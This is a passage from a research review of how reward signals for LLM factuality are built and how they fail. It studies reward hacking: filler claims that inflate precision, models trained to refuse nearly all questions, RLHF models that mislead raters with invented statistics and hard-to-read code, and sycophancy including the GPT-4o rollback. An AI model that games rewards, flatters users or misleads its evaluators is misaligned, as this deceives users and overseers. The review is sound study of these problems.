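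After training with a binary reward, the average biography in the first row still contained five claims that the evidence didn't support.

### Charging for each claim

In April 2026, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, proposed CURE, which charges a constant for every claim. The model reasons about a question, then writes a list of claims with a confidence for each. The list earns

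$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - 0.6)$$

where *z*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if claim *k* is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is the second rule in the table above, and it would pay for padding just as heavily. To prevent that, automated checks first test whether the claims are relevant, verifiable and consistent with the reasoning, and any list that fails gets −1.

The reward applies only to the tokens that state claims, not to those that state or discuss confidence, so the model can't raise its reward by changing how sure it claims to be. All the claim tokens still share the list's total reward, so claims aren't rewarded individually. How to direct a penalty at the faulty part is a separate problem. Liu and Wang had trained the model to state its confidence in an earlier stage. They had a larger model correct the confidence values in the model's own lists without changing the claims, then trained the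 model to prefer the corrected versions.

Liu and Wang first tried a single combined reward, adding a Brier term for each claim as RLCR does for a whole answer. This worked poorly, with the model stating more than 90% confidence for about 95% of its claims. They think the sampled answers varied so much in which claims they contained that GRPO got little signal from differences in calibration. RLCR's success on short answers evidently doesn't carry over easily to long ones.

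The final version of Llama-3.1-8B got 65.9% of its claims right on biographies. The reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reached 47.1%, and this is the source of the paper's headline improvement of 39.9%. But the results after each stage give the per-claim reward only a small part of the credit:

| Claims correct after | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to pass the automated checks | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
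| Confidence training | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| Per-claim reward | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

Most of the gain came from confidence training, which did not directly reward correct claims. The comparison with the earlier reward is also slightly uneven, because VeriScore extracted claims from the prose of the model trained with that reward, while CURE's model listed its own claims.

Changing the size of the charge affects the model as the derivation predicts. At a charge of 1, a correct claim earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so making a claim can never raise the score. Liu and Wang found that the model became conservative at this setting and left out more of the relevant facts. Whoever deploys the model can also use the confidence values to remove doubtful claims afterwards, but these values are only moderately informative. For pairs of FactBench claims with one right and one wrong,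 the model was more confident in the right one about 67% of the time.

### Rewards read from inside the model

A check might use fewer resources if it didn't need a search. Kalai and colleagues cited evidence that a model's internal activations can predict whether its answers are accurate. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, turned such signals into a reward.

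One method uses probes, small models that read another model's activations to predict something. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims in answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. One probe learned to find the claims, and another learned to predict which ones Gemini would label as hallucinated. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes then estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the problem. The reward is their estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic. Using the probes costs about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini.

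During training, the reward probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text generated by the model being trained. That model therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, though it could still find wordings that the probes score too highly.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but that figure is for a whole system that monitors each answer, writes 32 candidate corrections and inserts the best one. Only 10 of the 58 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 13 come from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting them while the model is still writing, which improves the rest of the answer. Adding the monitor and inserted corrections to the untrained Gemma cut hallucinations by roughly 30%. The paper shows that probes can supply a usable reward, but it is much less clear that such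 a reward makes a model hallucinate far less without the monitor and corrections. The probes also learned from Gemini's labels, so they probably inherit some of its mistakes.

### Do the gains hold up in other hands?

The results above come from the people who designed the rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, retrained several models with the VeriScore reward and the binary reward as baselines for their own method. They scored the models on a measure that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. Qwen3-8B hardly changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and 65.8 with the binary reward, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains on that model. The same rewards improved Llama, so the Qwen result is hard to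 explain by researchers tuning baselines less carefully than their own method.

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published a more thorough test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, in which they reran five methods. FLAME and FactAlign learn from preferences or labels collected before training, while KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO use reinforcement learning. FactGRPO is their name for the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They didn't test the binary retrieval-augmented reward, CURE or feature rewards.

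They first tried to reproduce each method's published results in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. FLAME improved factuality, but its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with a standard method, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, but a version retrained without part of the original data scored 2.6 points lower. FactGRPO gained 1 to 3 points of precision, while the original paper reported about 20. FAITH's average gain was about a quarter of the published one.

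They then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them together. The biography columns use VeriScore, and the fourth column gives the share of claims that were supported after filtering out irrelevant ones. TruthfulQA is a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Share supported | Share after relevance filter | TruthfulQA correct |
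|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest share of supported claims because its answers are about three words long. Apart from that, the only statistically significant improvement was FactGRPO's small gain on a combined measure of precision and coverage, and it disappeared when Amatya and colleagues changed the number of claims they expected from a complete biography.

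#### How filler earns reward

Amatya and colleagues call a claim "filler" if it is true but doesn't address the prompt. They found that the FactGRPO reward rises with the number of filler claims. One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it didn't know of him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The reward's precision term was 0.93 out of 1. If the model had only said it didn't know, that term would have been zero, because an answer with no claims has no supported claims. The reward therefore encourages the model to add filler when it doesn't know the answer.

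The relevance term should prevent this, but its weight of 0.1 is too small to outweigh the precision term. The Suarez answer came from a run without the relevance term, but a second run that included it behaved almost identically.

It is less clear that training on this reward caused the filler. In these reruns, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers. On a second set of prompts, the relevance filter lowered precision by 15 points for FactGRPO and by a similar 13 points for the original model. Better evidence that training produces filler comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' own experiment, where adding the detail term raised the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate.

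#### Credit for format and brevity

KnowRL's reward was designed for short questions and partly fails on long ones. One of its terms checks for formatting tags that the model never produced on open-ended prompts. Another looks up Wikipedia pages by title but is given a question instead. On short questions, the reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so refusing scores higher on average unless the model's chance of being right is above two-thirds. In four of the five training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions.

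On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released KnowRL model's correct answers fell from nine to two as its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that percentage leaves out refusals.

FAITH's reward model learned to accept any answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so a fragment can get credit. But FAITH's short answers probably come mostly from the earlier supervised stage, whose examples were all short. That stage alone cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and the average stayed there after reinforcement learning.

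When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, the FactGRPO reward ranked FactGRPO's own answers first, but only because the other models' answers all failed its format check.

These results are a good reason to distrust the published gains, but they don't show that the rewards can't work. Each method had only one training run on the common benchmark, using small adapters instead of full training, and FactGRPO ran for only 11% as many steps as in the original. A developer can therefore infer little about what full training would achieve from FactGRPO's failure to match the original gains.

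### When the evidence is missing or wrong

All these rewards depend on a verifier, which can fail even if the combining rule is good. VeriScore gives a true claim the same mark as a false one when its search finds no evidence for it. This rarely happens with claims about famous people, but the evidence for a claim about a local politician may exist only in a newspaper archive that the search doesn't reach.

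Amatya and colleagues measured how much the source matters by rechecking the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article. The share of the original model's claims that were supported fell from 35% to 14%, and the ranking of the methods changed. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, using the same kind of evidence as the verifier. Where they agreed, their label matched VeriScore's for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Human labels are imperfect too, as the two researchers disagreed on about a fifth of the claims.

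In training, wrongly rejecting true claims teaches a model to leave out facts that are hard to look up. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right about something obscure, and the search finds evidence for 60% of true claims on that subject. The claim then has a 54% chance of counting as supported. Because CURE deducts 0.6 for each claim, the model scores better by leaving it out. All-or-nothing scoring can make this worse. If a verifier wrongly rejects one true claim in twenty, an answer with twenty true claims passes only 36% of the time.

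The binary retrieval-augmented reward avoids this by penalising only claims that the retrieved documents contradict, and not those that lack evidence. But it also treats an invented detail about an obscure person the same as a true one if no document covers it. A model could learn to make its errors on subjects where no document contradicts them.

A false source is harder to notice. In the misprinted birthday example, a model that repeats the error gets credit, while one that gives the true date may lose points. The hand-labelling couldn't have caught such cases, because the labellers judged claims only against the retrieved evidence and were told not to use their own knowledge. VeriScore's 97% therefore measures how well it checks claims against its sources, not whether those sources are right.

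A developer could restrict the verifier to sources with a better record, but more claims would then lack evidence. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the wider web did. Some of the rest must be facts that Wikipedia omits, and some may be errors that have spread from one website to another. A verifier that only compares text with text can't distinguish between them.

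## How should raters label answers they cannot easily check?

Human raters can sometimes spot problems that a text-matching verifier can't, such as an unreliable website. But most raters have only a few minutes per answer and no special knowledge of the subject. Developers often ask them only which of two answers is better, so the reward also reflects whatever sways raters who can't check the facts.

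### From preference labels to a reward

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. The formula doesn't account for truth, so if 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, for whatever reason, the false answer scores about 0.41 higher.

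Training against the reward can make a model almost always give an answer that only a small majority of raters prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal case, in which training finds the best possible policy for a given reward and KL penalty. In that case, a reward gap of *g* multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by *e*^(*g*/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the false answer and the true one equally often. After training, the 0.41 gap leads it to give the false answer 60% of the time with β = 1, which matches the raters, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

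However, the kind of answer that wins most comparisons doesn't always get more reward on average. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters prefer the answer that agrees with a user's mistake 60% of the time, but in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring, they prefer it only 1% of the time. The log-odds of preferring agreement then average slightly below zero, so the reward favours correcting the user overall, because the strong preference in the few glaring cases outweighs the weak preference in the rest.

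### What sways raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and another group mark ten kinds of error in the same outputs. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would therefore tend to discourage a model from saying "I don't know", much as a binary reward does.

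The researchers also tested whether an answer's tone affects people's ability to spot errors. They instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and labelled 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' labels showed fewer. The researchers aren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but it is hard to see how bias would produce that reversal.

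Reward models learn the same preference. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models they tested consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when raters had rejected the answer. A model trained with such a reward model can therefore increase its reward by claiming more confidence without changing its answer.

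Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *FLAME* that standard rewards often favour longer and more detailed answers, which give a model more chances to state something false.

#### Do raters prefer agreement to truth?

Sycophancy is when a model endorses a user's view that it should have corrected. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels that Anthropic released. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage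 points.

Researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the appeal of agreement, because the correction gave no explanation and the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The sycophantic answer usually scored below a correction that explained the mistake, but it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

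Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less general than this work implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

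| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the user's claim is valid, raters who prefer agreement may just be preferring the right answer. But a reward model trained on many such cases could still learn to reward agreement in general. The datasets also differ sharply in how much raters prefer agreement when the claim is invalid. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. So the bias depends partly on who the raters are and why their preferences are collected.

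Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward sycophancy more, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it. Using raters who didn't write the prompts is an easy precaution, but it wouldn't remove the problem, which also appeared with Sharma and colleagues' independent crowdworkers.

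Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in finished reward models. For each factual question, a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply, and the researchers used the reward models to score 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The responses that endorsed the mistake received higher rewards on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. Sampling more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

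### Does training on preferences make errors more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the raters themselves. RLHF trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Raters then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

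| Task and source of the reward | Change in outputs that raters approved | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, from the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained story model cited invented statistics and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

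The setup may explain much of this, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model being trained received versions cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could only reward answers for sounding right.

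They then ran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. This result comes from one corrected setting, and they didn't repeat the human study. The model that reached 72% could still have become more persuasive on the questions it got wrong.

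So the original numbers are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about training in which whoever sets the reward can't see what would settle the question. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in a control run, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors fooled people far less often, which supports this reading.

In a less extreme example, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A fact check would miss the paltering, since every sentence in it may be true.

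#### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that a change in feedback caused similar trouble in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's underlying model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including memory and training data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

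The review process failed in a similar way to the reward, because both relied partly on user approval. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Automated evaluations looked good, but none that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the users' response.

### Should raters label truth separately?

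When raters give only a single preference label, they decide how to weigh truth against style. Suppose being true adds 0.5 to an answer's score and sounding authoritative adds 0.8. A false but authoritative answer then scores 0.3 higher than a true but hesitant one, and raters choose it about 57% of the time. With a separate truth label, the developer can decide how much truth should count, or reject any answer with a known error before considering style. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds such a true-or-false label to ordinary preference pairs.

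Asking raters about errors separately doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people whose only task was to mark errors missed more of them when answers were worded assertively. Raters also marked answers written for a different prompt as less factual, even though these were no more likely to be false and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. Apparently, an answer that looks bad in one respect also seems worse in others.

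A truth label therefore helps mainly when the rater has to look something up. One design would require raters to attach the passage that supports or contradicts each important claim. The corrected story experiment suggests that access to the source can make a big difference, although there it also gave the model the information it needed to answer. Three minutes with a source isn't enough. Wen and colleagues' raters had the story in front of them, and the trained model could still mislead them with quotations picked to fit the wrong answer.

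#### "Unsupported" and "false"

A rater who finds no evidence for a claim should not treat it the same as a claim that evidence contradicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguish the two in their grader, which labels a claim "invalid" if evidence refutes it and "unsupported" if it is an empirical claim without adequate evidence. It has other labels for contested claims, for matters of faith or values, and for personal experiences that nobody else could verify.

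Labeling unsupported claims separately from wrong ones lets a developer set a different reward for each. Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and later checks show that a third of "unsupported" claims are true. The average unsupported claim is then worth about −0.33, so deducting a full point would be too harsh if only truth mattered. A developer who wants justified answers might still deduct the full point, but the label records what evidence the rater could find, which may differ from what the model had. The label is most reliable when both have the same documents.

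#### "Cannot tell" as a verdict

Raters who must choose between two answers they can't check will choose on some basis other than truth. Suppose a false answer sounds more assertive than a true one, and only some raters can tell which is true and choose it. The table shows how the reward gap in favour of the true answer depends on what the other raters do.

| Raters who can tell | Others pick at random | 80% of the others pick the assertive answer |
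|---|---|---|
| 70% | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +0.41 |
| 30% | +0.62 | −0.24 |
| 10% | +0.20 | −0.94 |

Random errors weaken the reward for true answers without reversing it, but errors that raters share can make the reward favour false answers. In this example, that happens once fewer than 37.5% of raters can tell which answer is true. Collecting more labels averages out the random errors but makes the reward model more confident in the shared ones. If the raters who can't tell could answer "cannot tell" and the developer left out those replies, every remaining label would favour the true answer.

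Raters also need a reason to choose "unsure". Wen and colleagues paid raters $9 for a fully confident verdict on a program if it was correct, $1 if it was wrong, and $2 for "unsure". A rater who guessed at random and claimed full confidence would earn $5 on average. The researchers discouraged "unsure" because they wanted definite verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. But using this payment scheme to collect training labels would encourage raters to guess, just as a binary reward encourages a model to guess.

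The formula for a model's abstention reward can also set raters' pay. If a correct label pays $9 and an incorrect one pays $1, "cannot tell" would have to pay 0.75 × $9 + 0.25 × $1, or $7, to be the better choice below 75% confidence. A rater could then earn $7 per item without reading anything, the same problem that some search agents ran into. A developer could mix in items with known answers and check how often each rater chooses "cannot tell" on them. Hosking and colleagues similarly used mismatched answers to check attention.

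Even so, a "cannot tell" label doesn't help when raters wrongly believe they can tell. On the story questions, where confidence didn't affect pay, Wen and colleagues found that training the model led raters to approve more of its wrong answers with 100% confidence.

### Building preference pairs from fact checks

If people judge facts unreliably, a developer can let a program choose the preferred answer. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) ranked answers without human labels, using either their consistency with an external source or a model's own confidence in the claims. After Llama-2 was trained on these rankings, a larger share of its claims about topics outside that training were correct than after RLHF. Ranking by confidence doesn't require looking anything up, but it can't catch errors the model makes confidently.

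This work used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO takes the Bradley–Terry formula and replaces the score of an answer *y* with

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the policy gives the answer and π_ref(*y*) is the probability it gave before training. To fit the labels, the policy has to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

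Lin and colleagues tried using the most accurate answers available as the preferred ones, with Llama-2-7B on biographies. A version of the model that could look things up wrote the preferred biographies, and the same model without documents wrote the rejected ones. They compared these pairs with others in which the model wrote both biographies from memory and the preferred one had the higher FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy.

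| Model | Share of facts correct | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before training, with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| After DPO, both answers from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| After DPO, preferred answers from retrieval | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate biographies made the model much less accurate. It learned to write about 48 facts per biography instead of 36, but it had no documents to take them from at test time, so it invented them. Even if every preference label had correctly identified the more accurate biography, training on those labels would still have led the model to hallucinate.

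Lin and colleagues built their full method, FLAME, on this result. It first separates prompts that call for facts, such as a history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For the factual prompts, it trains on the model's own answers, with one reward for factuality and another for following instructions. It also drops factual pairs whose answers differ too much on the instruction-following reward, so that the model doesn't learn to be accurate by being unhelpful. On Llama-2-70B, FLAME raised the factuality score by 5.6 points over standard training. Lin and colleagues also reported that the answers were no less helpful, but Amatya and colleagues' reruns did not support that claim.

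Training on rankings of whole answers can reinforce errors, because the preferred answer may still contain some. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by rewarding only the true sentences in preferred answers and penalizing only the false ones in rejected answers.

### Labels that depend on what the model knows

The biography result suggests that a good label has to depend on the model as well as the answer. If one output gives the right birthday for an obscure person and the other is "I don't know", a rater with an answer key will prefer the birthday, even if the model gets it right only once in twenty attempts.

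A developer could instead sample the model's answers to each question, much as KARL does, and measure how often they are correct. If the share of correct answers exceeds the chosen cut-off, a correct answer ranks above "I don't know". If it is below the cut-off, "I don't know" ranks above any specific answer, even a correct one.

Human raters can't supply these labels, because they see only the two answers, not the model's record on the question. The labels also go out of date. "I don't know" may be the better answer for a small model but not for a successor that knows the answer, so a developer who reuses old pairs could train the more capable model to withhold things it knows. Truth labels don't have this problem, so developers have good reason to store those and recompute the preferences for each model.

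Ranking a model's own answers, as FLAME does, takes less work as a way to keep training within the model's existing knowledge, but it can't teach the model anything new.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Grading against an answer key removes the influence of tone, but keys contain mistakes too. Suppose the key is wrong on a question, and a model samples eight outputs, seven with the true answer and one with the key's false answer. With a binary reward under GRPO, the false output gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each true one about −0.38. The false output's advantage is larger because the model usually answers the question correctly.

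Errors in the reference answers also limit how large a penalty a developer can use. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and the model can't predict which, then even an answer that is certainly true has only a 95% chance of being marked correct. With a penalty of more than 19 points per error, the model would do best to abstain on every question. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only when the chance of being marked correct is above 90%. It would then withhold answers it is 94% sure of, because their chance of being marked correct is only about 89%.

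Developers can find some of these mistakes by having a person review questions on which the model's outputs agree with each other but not with the key. Many of these questions will turn out to be ones on which the model has a consistent misconception, so the person has to check a source and not just accept the model's answer.

### Can AI graders do better?

AI graders read quickly, don't need three-minute limits and can follow a long rubric. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports taking feedback from explicit rules or other models, to avoid inheriting raters' biases. But a grader trained on human preferences may already have those biases, as Leng and colleagues' reward models did.

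A prompt can correct some of this. Sharma and colleagues inserted an exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, and the Claude 2 preference model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. Without that exchange, when the model chose the best of 4,096 outputs from a system instructed to be sycophantic, its choice on the hardest misconceptions was sycophantic about 75% of the time. The figure was about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful output if there was one.

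The rubric can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on one rubric that emphasised it and on another that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The 2.95-point effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for values that would produce it, but a developer who adds "be supportive" to a rubric should probably also say what the grader must do when the user is wrong.

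To correct a grader's taste for stated confidence, Leng and colleagues tried two methods. One trains the reward model further on copies of each answer with different confidence scores, so that it prefers high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced calibration error on grade-school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The other method removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusts the score:

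$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score without the confidence statement, *r̄* is a running average of past scores, and *s* is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. Higher stated confidence increases the reward for an answer that scores above average and reduces it for one that scores below average.

The main attraction of this method is that it needs no answer key. But the reward is linear in *s*, so the best report is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the model's expected score is above average. Unlike the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, it never favors a report like 60%. Both methods also treat rater preference as a stand-in for correctness, so a persuasive falsehood that wins its comparison still gets a higher reward when the model sounds confident.

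Developers usually validate an AI grader by comparing it with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority of three authors on 92% of 299 examples, and matched expert labels on 93% of 99 held-out examples. That is probably good enough for measuring sycophancy in a dataset, but when the grader supplies a reward, it matters more where the errors fall. If the remaining 8% are scattered at random, a true answer still beats a false one in 92% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.4. If they are concentrated on confident claims about obscure people, the grader rewards invention on those questions, and the trained model will produce more such claims than the validation sample contained.

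## Which part of a faulty answer should the penalty fall on?

Even an accurate grade can discourage true statements if it applies to the whole answer. Under basic GRPO, penalizing an answer for one invented date also makes the true sentences around it less likely. A developer who knows where the error is can target the penalty more narrowly, but the effect on the surrounding text depends on how the training method uses the scores.

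Suppose a school buys 4 boxes of 25 pencils, gives away 30% of them and sells the rest for $2 each. A model calculates how much money the school takes in from the sales in five steps, but makes a mistake in the third, where it should have found that 100 − 30 = 70. The table shows the advantage each step could receive.

| Step | Outcome reward | Span reward, own score only | Span reward, own and later scores | First-error reward, own and later scores |
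|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 25 = 100 pencils | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2. 30% of 100 is 30 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3. 100 − 30 = 80 are left | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 4. 80 × $2 = $160 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 5. The school takes $160 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If half the outputs in the group are right, each token of this one gets −1. A span reward scores each passage separately, here +1 for a true step and −1 for a false one. A first-error reward does the same up to the first mistake and leaves the rest unscored. The last two columns also add the scores of all later steps to each step's own score, like the process-reward variant in *DeepSeekMath* but without its normalisation. One reason to count later scores is that a true step can still lead to a dead end.

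When each step receives only its own score, the span reward raises the true steps and lowers the false ones. When later scores count too, it lowers all five steps, and it lowers the correct second step as much as the false fourth one. Stopping at the first error avoids most of this. It also leaves steps 4 and 5 alone, which makes sense because they are false only because of step 3. Multiplying 80 by 2 gives 160, and a model shouldn't learn to avoid that calculation.

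The outcome reward is less crude than it appears in the table, because training averages over many outputs. If all eight outputs in a group begin with the same first step, and four succeed and four fail, the effects on that step cancel. Steps 3 to 5 appear only in failures, so they become less likely. This works when outputs share most of their steps, but it works badly for long biographies, where a true sentence may appear in only one output and take the full penalty.

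PPO can also find the faulty step by training a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from each point in an output. Suppose the model gets the subtraction right 80% of the time and makes no other mistakes. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer, the prediction is 0.8 until step 3 and drops to 0 after the error. An update based on the change in prediction puts the whole penalty on step 3, although nobody labelled it. Labels for individual steps are therefore most useful when the value model is poor, or when the method, like GRPO, doesn't have one.

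### Marking the false sentence

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check answers to factual questions, using passages supplied with each question. The workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, statements that were incorrect or couldn't be verified from the passages, and missing information. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to score each sentence for truth, another to score smaller segments for relevance, and a third to score the whole answer for completeness.

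One of their examples asks whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The model answers in two sentences, first that it takes longer, and then that this is because water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets −0.5 for truth and the second gets +0.5, whereas a reward based on overall preference gives the whole answer −0.35. The second sentence contains a true fact but uses it to explain a false claim, and a truth check on single sentences can miss this kind of bad inference.

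They used PPO to train T5-large, a small model from Google, and compared this reward with one learned from ordinary preference labels. Workers took about six minutes per question to provide either kind of label. The share of sentences without a factual error rose from 74.9% before this training to 78.1% with preferences and 81.6% with the finer feedback. These shares were measured with the same reward model used in training, but human raters also found fewer factual errors in answers to 200 test questions from the model trained with finer feedback.

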